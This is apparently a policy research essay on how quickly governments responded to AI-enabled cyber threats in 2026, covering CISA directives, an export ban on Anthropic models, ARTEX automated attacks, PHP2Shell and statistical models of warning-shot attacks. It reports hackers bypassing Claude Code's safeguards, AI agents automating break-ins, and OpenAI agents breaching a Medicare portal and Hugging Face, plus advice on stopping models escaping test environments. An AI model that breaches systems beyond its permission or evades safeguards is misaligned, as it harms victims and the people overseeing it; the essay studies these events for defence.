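| 27 August | 142 | Open letter from companies | Nobody |

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt with both AI models and the systems they might attack. It required agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order barred any use of the section on this scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. Officials completed the scheme two months later, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026).

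The order also gave agencies 30 days to start several defensive measures. CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. The budget office had to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects flaws, although Anthropic had written eleven days earlier that checking and repairing flaws was now the bottleneck.

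On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires federal civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must repair the riskiest flaws within three days and have 180 days to meet the new deadlines. CISA connected the directive to AI, which was increasing the number of known flaws and reducing the time available to repair them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, then adopted matching rules and made them compulsory by 7 December.

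On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a general-use model with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. The ban did not cover Mythos Preview.

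Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted Congress to define a fair and transparent process. Outsiders could not judge the dispute because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

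Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer of Anthropic sued soon after the department extended the controls. On 26 June the department let selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It ended the ban on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

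During the ban, the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urged leaders to disconnect systems that need not be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* points out that they cited no secret sources, so unlike with some earlier cyber warnings, readers did not have to trust evidence they could not see.

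The White House (2026) described the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse as a way to receive and repair flaws at unprecedented speed. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch to 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, and notes that participation is voluntary. GOLD EAGLE passes some reports to the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Pentagon first funded after the Morris worm of 1988. Two weeks after the launch, officials had not explained how companies could take part or how confidential reports would be protected. The main law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September.

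In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare. The letter described "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to an Axios passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories expected more frequent and more complicated attacks, but thought that AI could also help defenders repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years.

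### How quickly the government accepted the threat

The executive order ended R after 56 days because it bound federal agencies and gave them deadlines. CISA's directive followed eight days later, so R and D together took 64 days for repairs to federal systems. Anthropic had no measurable recognition lag, since it funded defence on the day it announced the model.

The government's figure depends on treating the April announcement as the first usable evidence. Some American officials had known for longer, because Anthropic was already discussing the model with them by then. The starting point could also be April 2025, when, according to AISI's results, models first completed expert-level hacking exercises. From that date, R was about 14 months, still far shorter than the nine years and two months TSA took to regulate pipelines after DHS confirmed the intrusions.

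Criminals and spies had already used weaker AI models in real attacks, but the June measures were mainly a response to what Mythos Preview had done when used by its maker and selected defenders. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that large companies with early access told the administration that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, so officials heard the warning from likely victims as well as from the developer.

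Fast recognition did not guarantee that defences would be ready. Federal agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the directive's repair deadlines. If most do so on time, H will be 244 days, or eight months. Fasano and colleagues judged that other models had reached similar capability after about five months. In June, Anthropic had predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, so its rivals began to catch up sooner than it had expected.

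### Hardening or restriction

The response included measures to harden systems, but the binding ones covered only the government's own civilian and military systems and the cloud services that agencies use. Hospitals, water companies and banks received advice, offers of tools and access to a voluntary clearinghouse. On the day of the executive order, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Project Glasswing, including power, water and health-care providers in more than 15 countries. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need similar help.

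The ban, the government's strongest action towards a private company, only restricted access. It lasted 18 days and covered one developer's models, so it could have delayed attackers by at most 18 days, or less if they could use a rival's model. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. A ban could still make sense if a safeguard had failed, because officials can restore access later but cannot undo an attack. But if Anthropic was right that the method revealed nothing new, defenders lost a tool and gained almost no time.

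Anthropic's own restriction was more useful because the company had planned how to use the extra time. Partners searched their software for flaws and repaired them in the months before similar models appeared. Withholding the model without giving defenders access would have postponed the danger and left the flaws in place. Project Glasswing still depended on one company's judgement about whom to include, and it helped Mozilla far more than it helped a volunteer who had a backlog of a hundred unread reports.

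### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, people could demonstrate the danger without waiting for an attack. An engineer could change a computer's clock, a mathematician could check Shor's proof, and the maintainers of OpenBSD could examine the flaw Mythos Preview had found. Pipeline companies, by contrast, had only general warnings, and the government kept the full extent of the intrusions secret.

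In each case, someone could also begin without a new law or a rival's consent. Companies could repair their own programs, NIST could organise a competition, and Anthropic could decide who used its model. The remedies made sense even to people who doubted the worst predictions, since replacing a faulty program is useful whether or not anyone attacks it. Having some kind of deadline also helped, although organisations can postpone the work more easily when the deadline is less certain. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, while governments chose 2035 for new encryption and Anthropic could only estimate when its rivals would catch up.

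These cases were chosen because institutions acted early, so they do not show how often that happens. All of them also involve computers, where one repair can protect millions of machines once people install it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because a few weeks' head start might have been enough for the defenders of important software. For a biological threat, a government would need vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, many of which take far longer to prepare.

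Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that the ban may discourage AI companies from disclosing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic disclosed one in April, and in June it lost the right to offer two of its models freely. A developer that finds signs of dangerous biological ability in its next model may now hesitate to tell the government unless a law requires it, and officials would then lose the kind of early warning that made the response to Mythos possible.

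## AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026, and the response

Attackers had been using AI models since 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 federal agencies were dealing with AI-assisted break-ins to their systems. These incidents are a better test than Mythos Preview of whether misuse of AI gives usable warning. They differ in how strong the evidence of AI's role is, how much harm they caused and whether any authority then issued an order.

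### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies worldwide. In *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, Egan and Nie (2026) call this the first known large-scale hacking campaign to run with minimal human involvement. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

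Anthropic knew the hackers had used AI because they did so through its own service, which its staff monitor for abuse. Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account. Some security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces for other organisations to look for on their own networks.

An Anthropic employee testified about the campaign at a House hearing that December, but no binding rule can be traced to it. In late February, Egan and Nie were still asking for the basic means to detect and investigate such attacks.

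### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Intruders used AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The speed at which the intruders changed their code during the attack was evidence that they were using AI.

The exposure of hundreds of millions of records did far more known harm than the Claude Code campaign, but led to little political reaction and no reported binding decision. People whose tax records have leaked may not notice anything for years, if ever, whereas drivers noticed the Colonial Pipeline shutdown within days.

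### Water utilities and Siemens controllers

In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. By early August dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. The hackers attacked programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The attacks affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. But Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, judged that the attacks caused only limited disruption.

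Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part in Minnesota. The closest evidence is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August. The agencies reported that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. They did not name the hackers or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Hackers had attacked Siemens controllers, among other devices, at water utilities, so AI may have helped there too. But the weaknesses were old, and hackers could have exploited them without AI.

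The agencies thought the hackers were still studying the controllers so they could cause disruption later. The advisory therefore came before most of the harm it described. It was also far more useful than the early warnings about pipelines because it was public, listed the exact models at risk and the industries that hackers were targeting most, and set out seven steps for protecting the controllers. An engineer could start the first step, listing every Siemens controller on site, the same day.

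But the agencies could only urge owners to take these steps. They noted that some owners may not realise their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor has remote access to them. Those owners are the least likely to act on voluntary advice.

Water utilities had no binding federal cybersecurity rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tried under President Biden to require basic protections, but Sabin recounts that it withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court. If that requirement ended the recognition lag, the withdrawal put the government back in the decision lag. TSA had been better placed after the Colonial attack because it already had emergency powers it could use. By 19 August 2026 there were several proposals to help water utilities, including legislation in the Senate, but none was binding.

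### ARTEX and automated attacks

Companies hire "penetration testers" to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX, a free program released in August 2026, uses AI agents to do this work. A user describes a goal in words, and the agents carry out the steps with little further help. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer, a Chinese security engineer, acknowledged in October that people were abusing the program, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it down, but others had already copied it. Researchers later found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

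The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. It had evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers had used the program since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, gives two examples. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Hackers also compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins.

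AI's role is much better established here than in the water attacks. Investigators examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and saw which AI models they used. Most of the models were Chinese, and cheap ones from DeepSeek were the most common.

Toner had warned that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and ARTEX is a good example. This free program made ordinary models useful enough for large campaigns, so attackers did not have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview. The first known misuse of ARTEX came in the month of its release. Estimates of the window that compare only the models can therefore be too long.

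Federal agencies then warned about the whole class of tools. In its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The next day, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026), the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach to resilience. On 5 December the FBI issued a broader notice describing ARTEX as one example of a shift to largely automated attacks. The notice names no victims, and Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that the bureau announced no arrests or charges.

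All of this was advice. Federal civilian agencies already had to follow CISA's June directive on repairing flaws, and CISA's November alert recommended the same method to everyone else. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the White House published in late November, describes a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. Such an announcement does not by itself end the recognition lag.

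According to CISA's alert, the new tools use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets, so defenders do not need to invent new protections. But an intruder who needs less than three hours may finish before anyone has read the alarm. The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A small water company without security staff would have to buy such a system to follow this advice.

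### PHP2Shell as a near miss

The fastest binding decision of the autumn followed an event that seems to have done little damage. About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying but nobody could exploit, so the maintainers did not fix them. In 2026 another team used AI to build working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The two flaws involved, which became known as PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade.

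The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to move faster than the repairs. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). By 27 October, within six days of the fixes, CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday the 29th to deal with the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The June directive had already set deadlines for urgent repairs, so CISA did not have to work out a new policy during the emergency.

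Two early accounts of the attacks can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because attackers may try thousands of servers and get into very few. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports "mass activity" soon after the fixes appeared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that by 26 October the confirmed successes were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. The lack of reported mass break-ins is only moderately reassuring, because a careful intruder might stay hidden for months, as the SolarWinds hackers did.

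Later findings made the escape look narrower. On 23 November, Arghire reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same attack path under certain conditions (*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). Ferreira blamed long-neglected maintenance and noted that there were few maintainers (*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026).

The 2024 decision to leave the bugs unfixed was reasonable if nobody could exploit them. But that judgement depended on what attackers could do at the time, and AI changed what they could do even though the code stayed the same. Other projects have presumably left similar bugs unfixed for the same reason. They could reduce their recognition lag with little effort by rereading those reports whenever AI models improve, instead of waiting for somebody to demonstrate an attack.

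By December people were arguing about whether PHP2Shell had been an emergency. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted to it and to other flaws that AI had found. One would expect this disagreement from Dillon's research on "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and it is as hard to settle as the one over the year-2000 repairs. The order to federal agencies was still a sensible precaution, because installing an update is a small burden compared with losing control of a server.

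### Whether a named company brings a faster response

Some of the strongest political reactions of 2026 followed accidents at an AI company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. No criminal or spy was involved, and the harm was small compared with the Mexican breach, but the company responsible was publicly known.

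| Incident | Who was publicly linked to it | Political reaction | Binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign | Chinese hackers, Anthropic's service | House hearing the next month | None traced to it |
| Mexican agencies | No AI developer took the lead in disclosing it | Little | None reported |
| US water utilities | Iranian hackers, allegedly | Proposals within weeks | None by 19 August |
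| OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Demands from Congress and 15 states within weeks | None reported |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Prime minister's criticism, plans for new rules | None reported by November |
| ARTEX | Many groups | Scandals in South Korea and Japan, US notices | None reported in the US |
| PHP2Shell | Nobody in particular | Emergency repairs | CISA order within six days |

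A named company seems to bring quicker demands for answers. A legislator can write to OpenAI and expect a reply, but cannot question an unidentified hacker in another country. The accidents were also more newsworthy than most break-ins. The South Korean and Japanese scandals are evidence that a public reaction doesn't require a familiar AI company to blame, because the public there reacted to attacks on banks without one.

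Binding decisions follow a different pattern. The only new order in the table came after PHP2Shell, where no company was on trial, but the fault was clear, a repair existed, and CISA had authority over the agencies that needed the repair. The older cases fit the same pattern.

Naming a company can also focus the response on that company rather than on protecting potential victims. In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and other US agencies published advice for AI developers on securing the closed environments where they test models, and on stopping models from escaping. The advice is voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. Such measures would make another Medicare breach less likely, but they would not protect a bank from criminals who run their own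 copies of ARTEX.

The Australian case also shows a weakness in relying on companies to report, because officials cannot react until they hear of a problem. The government lost about three months in which it could have checked other portals for the same vulnerability.

### How anyone knows that attackers used AI

The US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods, Egan and Nie wrote in February. In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the evidence came from four kinds of source, none of which covers all attacks:

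- **A developer's records.** Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude Code to do, but it has no such view of other companies' models or of open-weight models that attackers run themselves.
- **Traces on the victim's systems.** Attackers who change code or adapt failed requests unusually fast may be using AI. The traces are suggestive, but ordinary automated tools are fast as well.
- **The attackers' own equipment.** Researchers found ARTEX control panels because their owners had left them exposed. More careful attackers hide theirs.
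- **An official statement.** The Siemens advisory asserts that AI generated the scripts, and readers have to trust the agencies.

The first source may already be becoming less useful. Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, whose use American developers cannot monitor. Greig also reports that Amazon found hackers stealing the credentials that customers use to pay for AI services, then using those services to look for more credentials. The developer's records would then point first to an innocent customer. The attacks that developers disclose are therefore likely to include too many careless attackers and too few who avoid monitored services.

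People can also suspect an AI attack where there is none. In the week of the FBI's first ARTEX alert, Microsoft's office software failed, the aviation authority halted flights across the United States for hours, and customers had trouble reaching major banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to ARTEX, and technical faults explained several of them. Egan and Nie describe a similar scare in Australia in 2016, when the first online census crashed within hours. People suspected foreign spies, but months of investigation showed that a poorly built system and an amateur attack had caused the crash.

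Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board that would investigate AI's role in major incidents and publish its findings. It would resemble the disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, but with full-time staff and the power to demand evidence, which the earlier board lacked. A permanent board could judge with some authority whether AI had mattered in a given attack, but it would work slowly. Egan and Nie note that organisations take about eight months on average to find and contain a breach. An investigation would add to that time, while ARTEX went from release to worldwide use in three months.

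Knowing whether an attacker used AI would change little for most defenders. If CISA is right that the tools exploit familiar weaknesses, a utility should disconnect its exposed controllers whether or not an AI wrote the script. Attribution matters more to officials deciding how much to spend, since cheap automated attacks are likely to multiply. It also matters to anyone who wants to restrict AI models, because they need to know which models attackers use. US agencies now write "super intelligence" for all AI, on the administration's orders, so readers of official notices can't tell from the phrase how capable an attacker's model was.

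### Recognition or habituation

Repeated attacks of moderate size could gradually convince institutions that the threat is real. They could also cause habituation, with each new attack causing less alarm than the last. Those who proposed the criteria for warning shots expected habituation.

The first reading has some support. Over four months, American notices broadened from one maker's controllers in August to one hacking tool in mid-November and then to automated attacks in general. Officials who had previously only advised federal agencies about some threats could now order repairs within days. The Claude Code campaign had led to a hearing, while the PHP flaws led to an order before anyone had confirmed widespread harm. This fits the research on accumulated experience that DeLeo and colleagues cite.

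The case for habituation rests on the weak response to a series of breaches in autumn 2026. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts all disclosed breaches within a few weeks. In 2015, a breach at one personnel agency led the White House to order emergency repairs within eight days. The comparison is not quite fair, because a standing directive already imposed some of the same requirements in 2026, and nobody has established that AI was used in all of these breaches. But water companies and private hospitals had no comparable duty.

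A slow rise is easy to get used to partly because each victim sees so little of it. Firms that help organisations recover from attacks told Reuters that they had handled 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Lorden's formula gives a rough idea of who could notice such an increase. Suppose an observer tolerates one false alarm in ten years and knows the normal rate of breaches:

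| Breaches normally seen in a month | Delay in noticing a 30% rise | Delay in noticing a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 10 years | 12 months |
| 20 | 6 months | Under 3 weeks |
| 200 | Under 3 weeks | 2 days |

These figures are as optimistic as the earlier ones, but they show that pooling reports could greatly shorten the time needed to detect a rise. A single state's water regulator might not notice a 30 per cent rise for years, while a national agency that counted every serious breach could notice it within weeks. CISA is the obvious agency to keep this count, but its spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the new tools had affected. Without a published count, outsiders cannot tell whether the threat is getting worse or is only getting more news coverage.

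A name can partly make up for this. Journalists and security specialists began to call the wave of flaws and attacks "Black October", which let people discuss scattered incidents as one event. Irei's article raises the question of whether the month deserved the name.

Both readings may be right, but about different people. Security agencies evidently became more convinced with each incident, and their notices became more urgent. There is less sign that legislators or the owners of small utilities became more convinced. Most of the agencies already believed the threat before 2026, so they were never the main obstacle. The people who still have to accept it are those who could pay for or require defences outside the federal government. By early December, the attacks had brought them a lot of advice but very few new obligations.

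## Whether smaller attacks would come before a catastrophic one

The AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026 did moderate harm, and none was a catastrophe. Some people find this reassuring. They expect misuse of AI to get worse by degrees, so that an alarming attack comes first and leaves time to harden before a disastrous one. The argument has four premises:

1. Small attacks are much commoner than large ones, and will remain so.
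2. The first attack large enough to alarm institutions will therefore probably fall well short of a catastrophe.
3. People will understand what that attack warns of.
4. They will have time to build defences before the catastrophic attack comes.

Data on past attacks can test the first two premises. The other two depend on how institutions behave, and the history of biological attacks gives little support to either.

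### The odds that the first alarming attack is also a catastrophe

The severity of attacks often follows a power law, at least among the more severe ones. The share of attacks at least as severe as some level *x* is then proportional to *x* raised to the power −*a*, where *a* is the tail index. If *a* is 1, attacks at least ten times as severe are a tenth as common. A higher index makes very severe attacks rarer.

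Let *r* be the severity at which institutions recognise the threat, and *c* the severity of a catastrophe. Of all the attacks that reach *r*, the share that also reach *c* is

*p* = (*r* / *c*)ᵃ

If the size of each attack is independent of the sizes of earlier attacks, *p* is also the chance that the first recognisable attack is catastrophic.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) measured the index for terrorism from a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006. For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, *a* was about 1.4. If 12 deaths are enough for recognition and 1,200 count as a catastrophe, then *c* is 100 times *r*, and the formula predicts about one catastrophe among the 547 attacks. The deadliest attack in the database, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. Clauset and colleagues conclude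 that such attacks are not statistical outliers, because they lie on the same curve as the smaller ones.

Computer crime has a heavier tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal data and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for those that exposed more than about 70,000 identities.

| What the researchers measured | Index *a* | Chance *p* when *c* = 100*r* | Recognisable attacks per catastrophe |
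|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.2% | About 600 |
| Deaths and injuries in attacks in OECD countries, mostly rich ones | 1.0 | 1% | About 100 |
| Identities exposed in data breaches | 0.7 | 4% | 25 |
| Deaths and injuries in chemical and biological attacks | 0.5 | 10% | 10 |

Even in the last row, nine out of ten first warnings would be less severe than a catastrophe, so the data support the second premise fairly well.

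The cyber figure counts identities, which are a poor measure of harm to a hospital or a power grid, but financial losses have a similarly heavy tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimates indices below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020, which would put *p* above 1%. An index below 1 also means that the average loss does not stabilize as more losses are recorded, because eventually a new one is far larger than all the earlier ones. Actual losses have some upper limit, but an insurer or a ministry that plans around the average of past attacks will still underestimate the next very large one.

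The estimate for chemical and biological attacks is very weak. It rests on 19 attacks, and one of them, the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, accounts for 96% of the recorded casualties. Clauset and colleagues say the casualty count for Tokyo is too high. The other 18 attacks harmed about 200 people in total, so the database must have left out the 1984 poisonings in Oregon, which made 751 people ill. The stated margin of error alone allows *p* to be anywhere from 4% to 25%.

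### How long the warning lasts

A warning helps only if the catastrophe does not arrive during the hardening that follows it. Suppose that recognisable attacks occur at random, λ times a year on average, and that hardening takes *H* years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

1 − exp(−λ*pH*)

With two recognisable attacks a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

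| Hardening time | *a* = 1.4 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| Three years | 0.9% | 21% | 45% |
| Nine years | 3% | 51% | 83% |

Recognition and decision took roughly nine years in the pipeline case. At an index of 0.7, even if a warning would almost certainly come first, defenders could still have only an even chance of being ready. The fourth premise therefore matters more than the second, although discussions of warning shots tend to focus on whether one will occur.

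The recognition threshold also matters. Suppose an attack must be ten times as severe as before for institutions to respond, while attackers' behaviour stays the same. Catastrophes are just as frequent, but hardening starts later, and the first attack that institutions take seriously is more likely to be a catastrophe. With an index of 0.7 and three years of hardening, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the defences are ready rises from 24% to 37%. An institution that learns from near misses and failed plots in effect lowers *r*.

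### How AI could break the pattern

The first premise depends on future attacks being distributed by size as past ones were. Some evidence supports this. Clauset and colleagues found that the size distribution of terrorist attacks changed little over 38 years, despite new technology and the end of the Cold War. Maillart and Sornette found that data breaches became far more frequent until July 2006, but the proportions of large and small ones stayed the same. New tools may simply bring more attacks of every size.

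A sudden jump in attack capability would still be bad for defenders, because it would leave them less time to act on warnings. If AI made every attack ten times as severe, with *a* at 0.7, recognisable attacks would rise from two a year to ten. There would still be 25 of them for each catastrophe, but the chance of a catastrophe during three years of hardening would rise from 21% to 70%.

AI could also change the index itself. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) attributes the pattern to terrorist cells joining together and breaking apart, and predicts an index of 1.5, close to the measured value. If the size of an attack depends on how terrorists organise, AI that let three people do the work of three hundred would make large attacks relatively more common, and no past data could show this in advance.

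Skilled attackers may deliberately avoid giving a warning. The Chinese hackers who entered American pipeline networks around 2012 were developing the ability to disrupt them, but did not use it. Operators would have learned from a small demonstration which vulnerability to fix. Severity data cover only the attacks that people chose to carry out, so we can infer little from them about what a patient state is holding back. Less disciplined attackers, such as the criminals who used ARTEX, soon reveal what their tools can do.

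In computing, one flaw can also expose thousands of organisations at once, so an attack need not grow through intermediate sizes. Maillart and Sornette inferred that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many identities is hardly more work than taking a few. The harm then depends largely on what the intruders want. The SolarWinds hackers were spies and left most of their victims alone, while those behind NotPetya used the same method to destroy whatever they could reach. A defender who had seen only the espionage could easily have underestimated how much damage the method could do.

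### What biological attacks have taught, and to whom

The third premise, that people will understand the warning, has held up poorly in biology. In the autumn of 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars and other food at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, to test a plan to keep other residents from voting in a county election. The attack sickened 751 people and killed none. Public-health investigators suspected poor hygiene among the restaurants' staff. They learned that the poisoning was deliberate only a year later, after the guru publicly accused his own aides and police searched the commune's laboratory. The attack was large enough to notice and far short of a catastrophe, as the argument predicts. Yet no federal rule on buying pathogens followed, even though the commune had bought its bacteria from a commercial supplier.

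Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with thousands of members, tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, but both attempts failed. Neighbours of the cult's building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell in 1993, but nobody realised that it came from an attempted massacre. Genetic tests years later identified the anthrax bacteria as a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

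The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released some in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. Japan had had a failed biological attack and a moderate chemical one before the subway attack, but neither led the authorities to stop the cult in time.

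The most useful warning of the period came from a case in which nobody was harmed. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery, and police found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

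Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens in April 1996, less than a year later. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received the listed agents had to register with the government and document each transfer. The Harris case was only one cause, since the controls were part of a terrorism law that Congress passed after the Tokyo attack and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. But the case had revealed a specific gap, which Congress could close through a bill it was already considering.

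The 1997 rules covered transfers of dangerous biological agents but not possession. That changed after somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. Within weeks Congress restricted who could possess such agents, and in 2002 it required laboratories that held them to register and their staff to undergo background checks.

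Officials at first suspected that foreign terrorists or Iraq had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attack showed that trusted insiders could be a threat. Yet the government responded in part by expanding biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. It also spent heavily on anthrax vaccine, which would not protect against a disease that spreads from person to person.

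### When a disease spreads by itself

Anthrax, salmonella and sarin harm roughly the people whom the attacker reaches, but a contagious pathogen spreads from them to others, which weakens both the second and third premises. Suppose each infected person infects *m* others on average. If *m* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *m*) cases, including itself. That is two cases when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and the outbreak either dies out early by chance or grows until people change their behaviour, become immune or get a vaccine.

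If *m* = 2 and the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, an outbreak that starts with one case has about a 20% chance of dying out without any intervention. If it starts with five separate cases, the chance is about 0.03%. Real outbreaks die out more often than this, because a few people usually cause most of the infections, but there may still be few outbreaks between a handful of cases and a very large epidemic. A warning would have to come from one of these mid-sized outbreaks, and a power law that researchers fitted to bombs and shootings provides no evidence about how often they would occur.

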